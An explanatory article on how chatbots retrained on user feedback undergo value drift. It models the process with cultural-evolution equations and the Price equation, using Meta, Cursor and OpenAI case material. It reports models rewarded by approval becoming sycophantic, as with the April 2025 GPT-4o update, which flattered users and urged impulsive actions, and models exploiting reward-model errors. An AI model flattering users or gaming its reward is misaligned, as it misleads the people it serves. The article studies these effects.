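# Value drift in AI systems that learn from the people they talk with

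## How a chatbot learns from its users, and what cultural evolution models describe

Companies retrain their chatbots after release, at intervals ranging from hours to months, and some of the training material comes from users. This can cause value drift, a change in a model's norms over successive updates that no developer chose. A norm is the pattern in how a model responds to one kind of situation. For example, when many people ask a chatbot for its opinion of a business plan, some replies may be flattering and others frank. These competing ways of answering are called variants. If 70% of the replies are flattering, the norm for that situation is p = 0.7, where p is the share of answers that show variant A, in this case flattery.

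Predicting value drift means predicting how p changes when a company retrains its model on users' reactions. Researchers have already developed similar mathematics to work out how a custom spreads or dies out among people who copy one another.

### One update round

In an update round, a company deploys a model, collects signals from its users and retrains it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta did this with the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each round begins when Meta releases a new version, and users hold millions of conversations with it. Meta logs these conversations, filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and limits each character to 3% of the sample. Trained annotators then compare pairs of replies and pick the more engaging one. Meta uses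 these choices to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate a reply. It scores each reply, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that an annotator would prefer one to the other. If the scores are equal, an annotator is equally likely to prefer either reply; if they differ by one point, the higher-scoring reply should win about 73% of the time.

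Retraining uses these scores twice. First, a model writes several replies to each logged prompt, and the highest-scoring one enters the training set if its score clears a threshold. Then, during reinforcement learning, the chat model writes new replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for diverging from a reference model (here an average of earlier checkpoints). Before a full release, Meta gives the new version about a tenth of its traffic for a week and compares the results with another tenth on the current version. Meta deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, and seven of them raised engagement.

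Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, runs a much faster loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer, its coding model, and turns users' responses directly into reward signals. The company then adjusts the model's weights, checks the result against a set of tests and deploys it. The whole process takes about five hours.

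### Which signals developers train on

The most visible signals from users are thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, hearts, and written complaints. Hearts are sparse, and developers also look for signs of satisfaction in what users do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which describes Meta's training of a chatbot on heart reactions, lists other possible signals: whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day. Cursor tracks whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. A company can also train on the text of logged conversations, even if nobody rated them.

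A signal can also matter without entering the reward. Meta experimented with five user signals and used two, continued conversation and thumbs-up, to select training replies. It kept annotators' preferences as the main reward because user data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. But the week-long comparison before release still measured success by user engagement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar test that the company runs on ChatGPT, which looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. A developer could remove every rating from training and still choose which model to release based on users' reactions.

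King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, the finding is based on a notice in the chat interface, because the company's written policies don't mention AI training. Anthropic adopted this default most recently. Until September 2025, it trained on chats only if the user had opted in.

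The policies are vaguer about ratings. Only Anthropic and Google named user feedback as a source of training data; King and colleagues marked the other four companies as unspecified. This difference probably reflects how companies write privacy policies more than how they train their models. OpenAI was one of the four, but in May 2025 it disclosed that an April update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training.

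Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating a reply makes the entire conversation available for training, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company stores the whole conversation behind a rating for up to five years and may train on it. Business customers' conversations are mostly not used for training unless the customers opt in. So the people who shape the next version are mainly consumers who left training on, plus anyone who rates a reply. This group may want different things from other users.

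One version of a chatbot can learn from users' conversations with its predecessors. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company did not train the model on interactions with that same model, but did train it on interactions with its other products. It may use conversations from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding agent. The latest training data dates from 6 August 2026 and the model reached the EU market on 3 September, so ordinary users must have been talking to earlier models. The summary does not state how much of the training was text and how much was reward. OpenAI's 2025 post explains that the choice of reward signals and their relative weighting shape a model's behaviour, but it does not give the weights. Outsiders can therefore often work out the direction of a signal's effect, but rarely its strength.

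### Copying, unbiased and biased

The idea that customs evolve is old. Darwin argued in 1871 that languages evolve, with selection favouring some words over others, but for a century the idea lacked workable mathematics. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the mathematics came from two books, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman's *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981) and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Both borrowed from population genetics, which tracks the share of a gene variant from one generation to the next, and applied the same method to things that people learn from each other.

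The analogy with genes is deliberately loose. A child gets genes from two parents, whereas people pick up ideas from teachers, friends, books and strangers. Mesoudi (2025), in the tutorial *Simulation Models of Cultural Evolution in R*, requires only that culture varies between people, passes from one to another and, in many cases, spreads unevenly.

Unbiased copying is the baseline. In *Model 1* of Mesoudi's tutorial, each member of a new generation picks one member of the previous generation at random and copies that person's variant. If 70% of people hold variant A, each learner has a 70% chance of copying it. Writing p′ for the share in the next generation, the expected result is

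p′ = p.

A chatbot version of the same thing, with invented numbers: a model gives 10,000 opinions on business plans, 7,000 of them flattering. Users approve of 2% of the replies, whichever kind they are. That makes 140 flattering and 60 frank replies with a thumbs-up. A new version that imitates the approved replies will flatter 70% of the time, as the old one did. Users have given feedback, the company has retrained on it, and the norm has stayed where it was. For p to move in a steady direction, something has to make the copying uneven. (Chance can move it too. Researchers in the field reserve the word "drift" for random change of that sort, while value drift covers any change that no developer chose, whatever its cause.)

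A transmission bias is any systematic departure from copying variants in proportion to how common they are. "Bias" is used here in its statistical sense. Three biases matter most for chatbots.

Content bias favours a variant because of its content, regardless of who holds it or how common it is. If users press thumbs-up more often after praise than after criticism, flattery becomes more common with each round of training on that feedback. OpenAI thought that this kind of user feedback had probably amplified the flattery in its GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days.

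Under conformist bias, learners adopt the more common variant more often than its frequency alone would predict. In Mesoudi's example in *Model 5*, which starts from the same 70%, an unbiased learner adopts the majority variant with probability 0.7, and a conformist adopts it with a higher probability. Something similar happens to a chatbot if seven in ten raters prefer a short answer and the retrained model then gives the short answer 19 times out of 20.

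Prestige bias depends on who holds the variant, as when people copy politicians and celebrities more than their neighbours. Mesoudi's *Model 4* describes the family of biases it belongs to, in which learners copy some people more than others. Meta's annotators hold such a position because their preferences count for more in the reward than ordinary users' reactions. A user who rates fifty answers a day also outweighs one who rates none, and although this is due to activity rather than prestige, the mathematical effect is much the same.

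Forecasts from the same starting point differ depending on which bias is at work. A content bias towards flattery makes flattery more common even when only one reply in ten flatters, whereas conformist bias would make such a rare variant even rarer. Under prestige bias, the outcome depends on what the favoured raters happen to like, which cannot be inferred from p alone.

### From people to models

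In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues extend the study of cultural evolution from human customs to machines. They argue that intelligent machines now alter all three of the processes that make culture evolve: variation (which variants exist), transmission (how they pass on) and selection (which ones become more common). AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, added variation when it played a move that it estimated a human player had a one-in-10,000 chance of choosing. Chatbots take part in transmission because people learn from them. Recommender systems select what people see, and people in turn select among machine behaviours. Brinkmann and colleagues compare training on human feedback to a classroom in which the machine is a student that produces an array of solutions and humans are the teachers who choose the best.

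With that picture, the terms of the older models carry over as follows.

| In models of human culture | In a chatbot that learns from its users |
|---|---|
| Variant: a custom or belief | One way of answering |
| p: the share of people who hold variant A | The share of answers that show variant A |
| Learner: a member of the new generation | The next version of the model |
| The people whom the learner copies | The users and annotators whose signals enter training |
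| Generation | Update round |

The fourth row is the loosest match. In the original models, people display a variant and the learner copies it. Raters mostly choose between answers that a model wrote, so a variant that never appears among the candidates cannot be chosen, even if people would have liked it. Copying in the original sense does occur when a company trains on text that users typed, or when annotators rewrite a bad reply, as Meta's sometimes do.

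Chatbots also differ from the human models in the number of learners. In the human models, many learners copy independently, so one person's odd choice stays with that person. A chatbot is a single learner that serves millions. It pools all its users' signals into one set of weights, so a mistake in the pooling affects everyone at once. The people it learned from then read its answers. In Mesoudi's simplest simulation, the old generation supplies the variants and drops out, whereas chatbot users stay. By the time they rate the next version, they have spent weeks reading the last one's answers, which may have changed what they like.

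Developers also step in on purpose. Cursor's experience is a good example because the norm is easy to count. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to users' code. Risky edits could be penalized but clarifying questions could not, so over successive rounds the model asked more and edited less. Jackson and colleagues write that the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. No one at Cursor had chosen this change, and the team adjusted the reward after noticing it in monitoring. An equation for p describes the drift but not the correction. Models of copying are therefore best read as forecasts of how a norm will change between interventions, which can help developers decide when to intervene. They are least reliable for norms that developers watch closely, but may do rather well for the many norms that nobody has thought to measure.

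### Convergence, polarization, minority capture

Brinkmann and colleagues describe two opposite possible futures. A handful of dominant models could reduce cultural diversity, or personalised models could reinforce each person's existing worldview until people no longer share a picture of the world, which they call a "Tower of Babel". They warn separately that unrepresentative experts who design and evaluate machines may pass on their own biases. These are conjectures, and the paper has no equations for predicting when each outcome would occur. Models of copying can provide those conditions once each outcome is defined in terms of p.

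Convergence means that variants disappear until one norm holds for everyone. Either p goes to 1 and every user who brings a business plan gets flattery, or p goes to 0 and none does. Polarization means that separate groups settle on different norms and stay there, with p near 1 in one group's conversations and near 0 in the other's. A chatbot can polarize only if it has some way to treat groups differently, such as a memory of each user or separate versions for separate customers. King and colleagues found features that personalise conversations at four of the six developers, and Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

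In minority capture, the model's norm follows the preference of a small share of its users. This can look the same as convergence from the outside, because everyone receives the same kind of answer in both cases. Telling them apart requires comparing the people who supplied the signals with the people who did not, and hardly anyone outside the companies has the data to do that.

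## How keeping some answers and discarding others moves a norm

Convergence, polarization and minority capture develop over many update rounds. In each round, a judge (a user, an annotator or a reward model) favours some of the model's candidate answers, and the next version learns from those. If the favoured answers are more flattering than the average candidate, the next version will probably be more flattering too. Evolutionary biologists have an equation for calculating the size of this change.

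### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who had moved into population genetics, worked it out around 1970. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is how strongly an answer shows a trait. For a yes-or-no trait, z is 1 if the answer shows variant A and 0 if it doesn't. The average, z̄, is then the norm p, and Δz̄ is the change in p from one version to the next. An answer's fitness, w, is its weight in the next version's training, which is 1 if the judge keeps the answer and 0 if the judge discards it. The average fitness of all the candidates is w̄. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when answers with a high z tend to have a high w. Δz is the difference in z between a training answer and the answers the next version gives after learning from it, and E is an average over all the candidates.

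The first term is selection among answers. The second covers whatever training changes in passing the kept answers on.

Suppose a model writes six answers to a question about investing a bonus, and two of them recommend a risky gamble. The mean of z is 2/6, or 0.33. A judge keeps one risky answer and one safe one, so average fitness, w̄, is 2/6. The covariance is the average of w times z, which is 1/6, minus the product of the two averages, 1/3 × 1/3. The result is 1/18, which divided by w̄ is 1/6, or about 0.17. If the next version reproduces exactly the mix it was shown, the second term is zero and the mean rises from 0.33 to 0.50.

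Keeping one of each favored the risky answers, because this judge kept half of them and only a quarter of the safe ones. On average over many prompts, a third of the answers kept by a neutral judge would have been risky.

The 0.17 is the selection differential, the average value of the answers kept for training minus the average of all candidate answers. Animal breeders call this quantity S and use it in the breeder's equation, R = Sh², where R is the resulting change in the offspring and h², the heritability, is the fraction of S that the offspring inherit. A chatbot may also inherit only part of S. If the next version recommends the gamble 45% of the time after training on a 50% mix, the second Price term is −0.05 and about 70% of the selection differential has been passed on. The model may have learned only part of the shift toward the kept answers, or other training may have reversed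 some of it. The second term can also be positive, for instance if training on unrelated prompts makes the model recommend the gamble more often.

Companies often add text that the model did not write to the training set. The standard equation does not cover this, since it requires every member of the new generation to descend from the old one, but Frank also gives a version that allows for newcomers. Suppose half of the training set in the example consists of human-written answers, of which 10% are risky, and the other half consists of answers the judge selected, of which 50% are risky. The combined set is 30% risky, so the norm falls from 0.33 to 0.30 even though the judge favours risk. Outside text can therefore outweigh a judge's preference, or hide it from anyone who looks only at p.

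The Price equation describes populations, but it can also be applied to a neural network, which has a single set of weights. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) starts with a population of slightly different parameter settings, lets it shrink to a single setting, and recovers the update rules of common training methods, including stochastic gradient descent. Applying the equation to norms is simpler, because the population is the many answers a model gives.

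A more serious objection, from the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the science writer Roger Highfield, is that the equation is a tautology, which can fool people into thinking they have built a model of something. Frank, who had called it a tautology himself, agrees but defends the equation as a useful way to separate selection from everything else. He also concedes that its abstract form does not contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds. The equation is exact for a round that has already happened, but to forecast the next one, somebody has to supply w by predicting how the judge will choose among answers the model has not written yet.

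### Training on a reward is selection too

Reinforcement learning doesn't throw answers away, but its rewards and its penalty for leaving the reference model also add up to selection. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective, for a given prompt, as maximising

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, π(y) is the probability that the new model gives that answer, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old: it is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's answers. A large β makes moving expensive.

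The ideal solution has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the solution above, π*, from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For any choice π, the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities in π* add up to one. The first term is the same for every π, so the best choice is π*. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists knew it before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

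It is also the selection term of the Price equation. If an answer's fitness is w = exp(r/β), then Z is the average fitness w̄. Training gives each answer a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, rather than keeping or discarding it.

When there are only two variants, Z cancels out of their odds. If every answer with variant A receives Δr more reward than every answer with variant B, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(Δr/β). In the earlier example, risky answers start at p = 0.33, or odds of 1 to 2. Suppose they receive one point more reward than the other answers. With β = 1, their odds rise by a factor of 2.7 and p becomes 0.58. With β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4 and p becomes 0.79. With β = 0.25, the factor is 55, which would raise a variant that began at 1% of answers to about 36%. A variant with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its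 reward.

These figures are limits that real training may not reach. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used β = 0.0001 for their experiments with small models. At that value, the formula would multiply the odds by e to the power of 10,000 for each point of reward, which no finite run of training could do. With a penalty that weak, how far the norm moves depends mostly on when training stops. So the formula reliably predicts the direction of the change, but even an outsider who learned both r and β could overestimate its size.

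Users' choices can lead to the same formula without any reward model. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures per prompt, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these picks, and developers can train new models on it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed this kind of loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their version, users pick one of K candidates and the next model trains only on the picks. As K grows, one round approaches the exponential formula with β = 1, and t rounds approach it with β = 1/t. Each retraining therefore acts like loosening the penalty further, even though nobody has changed a setting.

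The effect is weaker with few candidates. If users choose between two answers and the risky one again has a one-point advantage, they pick it in 73% of mixed pairs, and p rises from 0.33 to 0.44 in one round instead of to 0.58. Later rounds raise it the rest of the way.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the gain in each round is at least proportional to how much the candidates vary in reward (strictly, to the variance of exp(r)), and that this variance eventually vanishes. Selection removes the variation it depends on, so if every candidate is risky, even a judge who loves risk has nothing left to choose between.

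### A test on two small models

One researcher tested this arithmetic in 2026 on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The researcher first fine-tuned the models to have either a taste for risk or a tendency to write insecure code. For risk, z̄ was the share of answers that picked a risky gamble. For insecure code, each model answered three fixed questions about its own coding habits, and its original version scored the answers from 0 to 1. The second measure therefore captures how a model describes its code, and the code itself might be better or worse than it says.

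In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to each prompt. A judge, also a language model, compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it judged best. The researcher fine-tuned the model on the kept answers, measured the trait again on prompts held out from training, and started the next round. The judge, the source of the candidates and the alternative answers varied between runs.

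The simplest forecast sets the second Price term to zero, so the next value is the average of the kept answers. Over 340 rounds, this forecast was off by an average of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. Some of the remaining error must be noise, because the researcher estimated each value from a limited number of answers. Some also comes from the second term, because training brought the value close to the kept average but not exactly to it.

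Using this rule requires knowing which answers the judge kept. To predict their selection differential, the researcher multiplied two measured quantities, spread and agreement. Spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the six candidates. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait, running from −1 (the judge always prefers less of it) to 1.

The product follows from the Price equation because a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, one for the trait and one for fitness. When a judge always keeps two answers out of six, the fitness part hardly changes between rounds. It is also close to one if the judge's scores follow a bell curve, because the best two of six then lie about one standard deviation above the average. The change in the trait therefore depends mainly on how much the trait varies and how closely the judge's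 taste tracks it.

Across the 367 rounds for which the researcher had logged the judge's scores, spread times agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in the selection differentials (R² = 0.80). Agreement was calculated from the same scores that determined which answers were kept, so a fairly close match was almost guaranteed. The result shows that this shortcut loses little accuracy, but it hardly tests whether anyone can predict drift.

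The better test forecast where each run would end using only its first round. The researcher held spread, agreement and the make-up of the candidate pool at their first-round values and applied the rule repeatedly. The average error was 0.118, against 0.431 for assuming no change. The forecasts also stayed fairly accurate further ahead, with an error of 0.100 one round ahead and 0.130 four rounds ahead, while the error of the no-change forecast grew from 0.31 to 0.43. Most of the movement came early and then levelled off, as one would expect if selection reduces the variety of answers left to choose from.

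Predicting no change is a weak baseline when runs move this much. A stronger one would be to guess that every run ends near 1 if agreement starts positive and near 0 if it starts negative. Still, an average error of 0.118 after several rounds is good for such a simple rule.

The researcher also simulated the random error that real runs have in measuring the trait, in the judge's picks and in training. The simulated runs then wandered about as much as the real ones and reversed direction about as often, 1.22 times per run compared with 1.20. Bands meant to contain 80% of the real final values contained 89%, so they were slightly too wide. The trait also moved as the rule would suggest in two single-run trials, one that restored variety among the candidates and one that replaced the judge.

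In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found related evidence in a more realistic setting, the ordinary training of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Safety-related values strengthened while the model learned from example answers and weakened during direct preference optimization, Rafailov and colleagues' method for training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Sun and colleagues could predict the changes in this second stage before it began, using the preference data and the model's internal activations on it, with a rank correlation of 0.741. The result covers only one stage of training with a fixed dataset, but it supports the idea that a measurement taken before an update can show which way a norm will move.

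The loop experiment was limited to models that are tiny by current standards, a few rounds per run, and two traits. Every update was plain fine-tuning on selected answers, without a learned reward or reinforcement learning. The judge was a language model rather than a population of users. Agreement, which the forecast treats as a constant, changed during the runs. The researcher traced most of the remaining forecast error to this change, and in one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, it made some runs drift up and others down.

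### Why drifting agreement matters most

Larger models or longer runs might change how fast a norm moves. A change in agreement can reverse the norm's direction, and this can happen in more ways with real users than it could in the experiment.

The first can happen without any change in users' tastes. Agreement is a correlation within the current pool of answers, and training keeps replacing that pool. Suppose users enjoy some encouragement but find gushing embarrassing. When a model's replies range from blunt to warm, users give more thumbs-up to the more flattering ones, so agreement is positive. A few rounds later, the replies range from warm to gushing, and the same users prefer the less flattering ones, so agreement is negative. A forecast based on the first round would show p rising to 1, but p would stall or fall.

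Reward models have a similar problem. Once the chat model has changed, a reward model trained on its earlier answers must score answers unlike those it learned from. The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. Wolf and colleagues tried this over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter chat model, using a much larger reward model in place of human raters. Retraining brought the reward model closer to the simulated raters' preferences, especially when they kept the comparisons from all earlier rounds. However, the gains shrank after the third round, and the chat model still exploited some of the reward model's errors.

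Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, are more pessimistic, because the chat model writes the answers on which its reward model will be retrained. If the chat model has found a kind of answer that the reward model overrates, the next training set will be full of such answers, and in their analysis retraining can reinforce the error instead of correcting it. Differences between the reward models may explain why the two papers disagree. In small-scale tests, Gauthier and colleagues found this collapse particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted, whereas Wolf's reward models, given enough accumulated data, kept getting closer to their target. Whether retraining corrects or reinforces a company's errors probably depends on how well its reward model represents the norm in question. A subtle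 norm, such as when reassurance becomes flattery, seems more likely to cause trouble than answer length.

Both papers assume that people's preferences stay fixed. But in the model that Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) present in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, users' preferences shift slightly towards the latest version's output after every round, so agreement with whatever is already common tends to grow by itself. If training uses only users' picks, a variant with a large enough head start displaces all the others.

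There is some evidence that real people shift too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study in which extensive use of a language model for writing led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer. The study measured what people wrote with a model's help, not which answers they would reward. But if users come to regard the model's neutrality as the normal way to write, their ratings could start to favour it.

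Finally, the group of people who supply the signals changes. The experiment's judge took part in every round, but users who dislike a new version can stop rating it or leave. If those who dislike flattery leave first, approval of flattery rises among the remaining users, even if none of them has changed their mind.

A developer can measure spread before release by sampling a few thousand answers. Agreement is harder to measure because it depends on how users react to the current version, and a figure from last month covers only that month's users and answers.

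## What users reward, and how approval changes a model

Users' approval can act as a content bias. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 2% of frank replies about business plans and 2.2% of flattering ones. A new version of the model that imitates the approved replies will flatter slightly more often, and if users' tastes stay the same, each later round of training will make flattery more common.

### How a small preference accumulates

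Let s be the extra approval that variant A gets relative to variant B. In the example s = 0.1, because 2.2% is a tenth more than 2%. If A makes up a share p of all answers, its share of the approved ones is

p′ = p(1 + s)/(1 + sp)

and this becomes the norm of a version that imitates them. Each round multiplies the odds of A over B by 1 + s. Going from 20% flattery (odds of 1 to 4) to 80% (odds of 4 to 1) means the odds must grow sixteenfold, which takes about 29 rounds when s = 0.1 and about seven when s = 0.5. With rounds as short as Cursor's five hours, 29 of them would fit into a week. At the pace of Meta's character chatbots, they would take between two and three years.

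Flattery increases slowly at first. If it starts at 1% of answers and s = 0.1, it gains only a tenth of a percentage point in the first round and takes about 34 rounds to reach 20%. Near 50%, it gains 2.4 points a round. A developer who only compares each version with the one before could easily miss the early increase.

*Model 3* in Mesoudi's tutorial produces the same S-shaped curve from a slightly different equation, p′ = p + p(1 − p)s, where s is the probability that someone who holds B switches after meeting someone who holds A. The equation also fits training on users' choices between two answers. In that case, s is the margin by which A beats B in pairs that contain one of each. Mesoudi warns that other processes also produce S-curves, so an S-curve alone is not enough to identify a content bias.

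Reinforcement learning leads to the first equation as well. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive an algebraically identical formula for the change in a yes-or-no trait. Here 1 + s is the average of exp(r/β) over the answers with variant A, divided by the same average over the answers with variant B, where r is an answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. Because exponentials give most weight to the highest scores, a few exceptional answers can determine whether variant A becomes more or less common. Suppose every frank reply scores 1, while nine in ten flattering replies score 0.5 and the tenth scores 3. Flattering replies score lower on average (0.75), yet with β = 1 their odds rise by 28%. With β = 5, a much stronger penalty, their odds fall by 4%.

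### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* is an unusually direct public test of approval as a training signal. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could hold down on a reply and choose a heart, which they did for about 0.1% of messages. Meta's researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts were more closely related to whether people came back. Users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

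In the raw data, a model that never predicted a heart would be right 99.9% of the time, so the researchers assembled a million training examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. They then trained a reward model on these examples to estimate how likely a reply is to earn a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests.

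They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
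| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% rise is about 280 more per million messages. The smaller rise, from the 0.1 weight, is 97 per million, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 187, so the true effect could be close to zero. The researchers describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. The gap of 0.25 points between the first and last versions is easier to interpret. By the usual conversion, it implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer roughly 56% of the time.

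Most of the visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Training on hearts also made the model say goodbye at odd times. The version with a weight of 0.1 answered one greeting with a farewell, and the version with a weight of 0.3 said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish.

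Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation that went well, which is also where farewells occur. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The covariance in the Price equation is positive whenever a trait and approval occur together, whatever the reason, so training on hearts favours farewells even if users don't care for the word "bye" itself. Follow-up questions, by contrast, keep a conversation going, so they seldom appear where hearts do, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many as the baseline.

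If "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, s in the recursion is about 1, and imitating the hearted messages would raise the rate of farewells from 0.72% to 1.4% in one round and 2.8% in two. The heaviest weight produced the same 2.8% in a single training run. The match is probably luck, since Meta trained against a reward model instead of copying messages, but a doubling of approval is enough to explain an increase of this size.

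Nie and colleagues found the same problem with thumbs-up ratings on Meta's character chatbots. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when pleasantries are common. They also tended to rate concrete answers rather than the clarifying questions that came before them, so a reward model trained on their ratings favoured long answers over questions. Partly for these reasons, the team judged such models unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

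Hiding a trait from the reward model may not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, and the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the chat model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Selection by the reward model could also have contributed, because an exuberant reply still reads as exuberant without its emojis.

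### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, user approval helped to change ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind the chatbot, with several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

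A week after the release, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company thought they had likely amplified the shift. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. The account includes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

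The explanation is consistent with how weighted rewards add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a flattering reply 0.3 points below a frank one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.4 points above. If the thumbs reward has 30% of the total weight, the flattering reply scores 0.09 points lower overall, and flattery becomes rarer. At 50%, it scores 0.05 points higher, and flattery becomes more common. The two replies score equally when the weight is about 43%. Near that point, several small changes that each look harmless could together reverse the drift.

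OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The A/B test's measures included thumbs ratings, which were also part of the new reward, so a model trained to win approval would do well on them whether or not its answers had improved. Averages across users can also hide harmful behaviour towards the few people who reward it.

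The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But a company that judged its chatbot by whether users came back could still end up rewarding sycophancy. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and trained a model to predict how users would respond to each reply.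 In simulated conversations, choosing replies only by how likely users were to agree with them raised predicted retention 95% as much as using a mix of 26 signals. Rewarding agreement and similar signals also made the simulated users write shorter messages with fewer signs of distress, which the researchers interpreted as people disclosing less, not feeling better. The mixed objective avoided these side effects in simulation, and a model trained on it raised retention in a live test.

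### How strongly people prefer agreement

The speed of drift depends on s, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) estimates something close to it from three collections of human choices between answers. A language model rated how far each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-level scale, and the researchers compared the ratings of the preferred answers with those of the others. The last column below is an illustrative calculation. It treats each choice as a vote between an answer that agrees more with the user and one that agrees less, ignores ties, and uses the equation from *Model 3*.

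| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Rounds from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | about 16 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% | about 16 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | about 56 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these preferences weak, which is fair for a single choice. But over enough rounds, even the weakest preference would change the norm if nothing opposed it.

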